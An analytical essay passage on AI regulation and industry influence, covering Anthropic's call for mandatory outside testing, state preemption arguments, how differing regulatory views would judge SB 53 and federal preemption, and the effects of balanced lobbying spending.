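A company's support for regulation is more informative when the rules could hurt its business. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026, Amodei wrote that the transparency laws Anthropic had backed were no longer enough. He called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, which could include Anthropic's most valuable products.

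The proposal covers only models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, which exempts most small companies (Quartz, 2026). *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, objected that only rich companies could afford independent testing, but the exemption largely addresses that concern. A better objection is that Anthropic may expect to pass the tests more easily than its rivals. If Anthropic kept supporting the agency after one of its own models failed, that would be strong evidence of sincerity.

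Other groups can also be judged by whether they keep a position when it works against their interests. OpenAI's support for audits would mean more if it continued after an audit whose findings damaged the company. A nonprofit that evaluates models would be more credible if it supported mandatory testing even when a government laboratory would do all the work.

### When an industry argument is correct

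CCIA is right that conflicting state laws cost companies money, even though its $600 billion estimate is badly inflated. Believing that these conflicts are costly doesn't mean an official has been captured by industry. In their study of public comments, Tran and colleagues note Carpenter's similar point that a rule matching one group's preferences does not in itself prove capture.

But a true argument can still lead officials to ask too narrow a question. Overriding state laws looks like the obvious answer if officials consider only what it costs companies to follow 50 of them, but they may prefer floor preemption if they also ask which protections people would lose. The former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue over technical details because they have far more data than their critics. An investigator should check whether officials tested the claim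 with someone who had no stake in it, and whether they heard about the drawbacks of accepting it.

### Where the verdict depends on the standard

The experts in the Wei study named 14 goals for AI regulation. Almost all of them mentioned preventing harm, but four or fewer mentioned innovation, fairness or transparency. Careful people can therefore disagree about whether the same change to a law is capture or an improvement. The table shows how people with four common views would judge two of the changes discussed above.

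| View of good AI regulation | Replacing SB 1047's audits and release ban with SB 53's disclosure rules | Overriding state frontier safety laws in exchange for federal audits |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent catastrophes, even at a high cost | A loss for the public | Good only if the federal duties are stronger than the state duties they replace |
| Collect evidence before setting strict rules | Probably an improvement | Acceptable if developers still have to disclose risks and incidents |
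| Rely on general law | An improvement, though SB 53 is still unnecessary | Mixed, because it removes some special rules and adds others |
| Put present harms such as discrimination first | Mostly beside the point | Little effect if states can still regulate businesses that use AI |

Better evidence about AI might settle these disagreements, but more evidence about lobbying wouldn't. If audits repeatedly found dangers that companies had missed, people who wanted to wait for evidence would have a reason to support audits. If audits found only what companies had already disclosed, the case for dropping the audits would be stronger.

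Some complaints about industry influence don't depend on which AI policy is right. A witness who hides a large shareholding makes it harder for lawmakers to judge a bill, and so does a company that tells them something it knows to be false.

### Whether balanced spending cures the problem

Leading the Future and Public First appear to have spent broadly similar sums on the 2026 midterms, which is better than one side spending alone. Stigler expected the public to lose because it is too scattered to organise, but rich donors who fear an AI catastrophe can pay for some of that organising.

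A law can still be bad when opposing networks spend similar sums to influence it. Suppose one network wants mandatory testing before release and the other wants no testing. Lawmakers might compromise by requiring tests three months after release. If the main danger is that a model helps someone build a weapon in its first week, the compromise could lose most of the benefit of testing while keeping most of the cost.

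The two networks also fight mainly over how strictly to regulate AI developers. Someone who cares most about discrimination in hiring, or about a data centre next door, can't assume that either network will speak for them. Other organised groups may be heard on their own issues. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies would press an AI regulator to protect them from competition, which could distort the rules in a different direction.

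Campaign spending can also make legislators more dependent on donors, even if the two sides' money cancels out at the polls. A legislator who watched the Bores primary might conclude that sponsoring an AI safety bill is safe only with a wealthy backer, and might then avoid positions that the backer dislikes.

Wei and colleagues put more hope in building technical expertise inside government, funding researchers independently, and involving civil-society groups before drafting begins. They call these proposals preliminary. Some of the expert staff would probably come from AI companies, but a committee that could check a developer's claim about incident reporting itself would need to trust the developer and its critics less.
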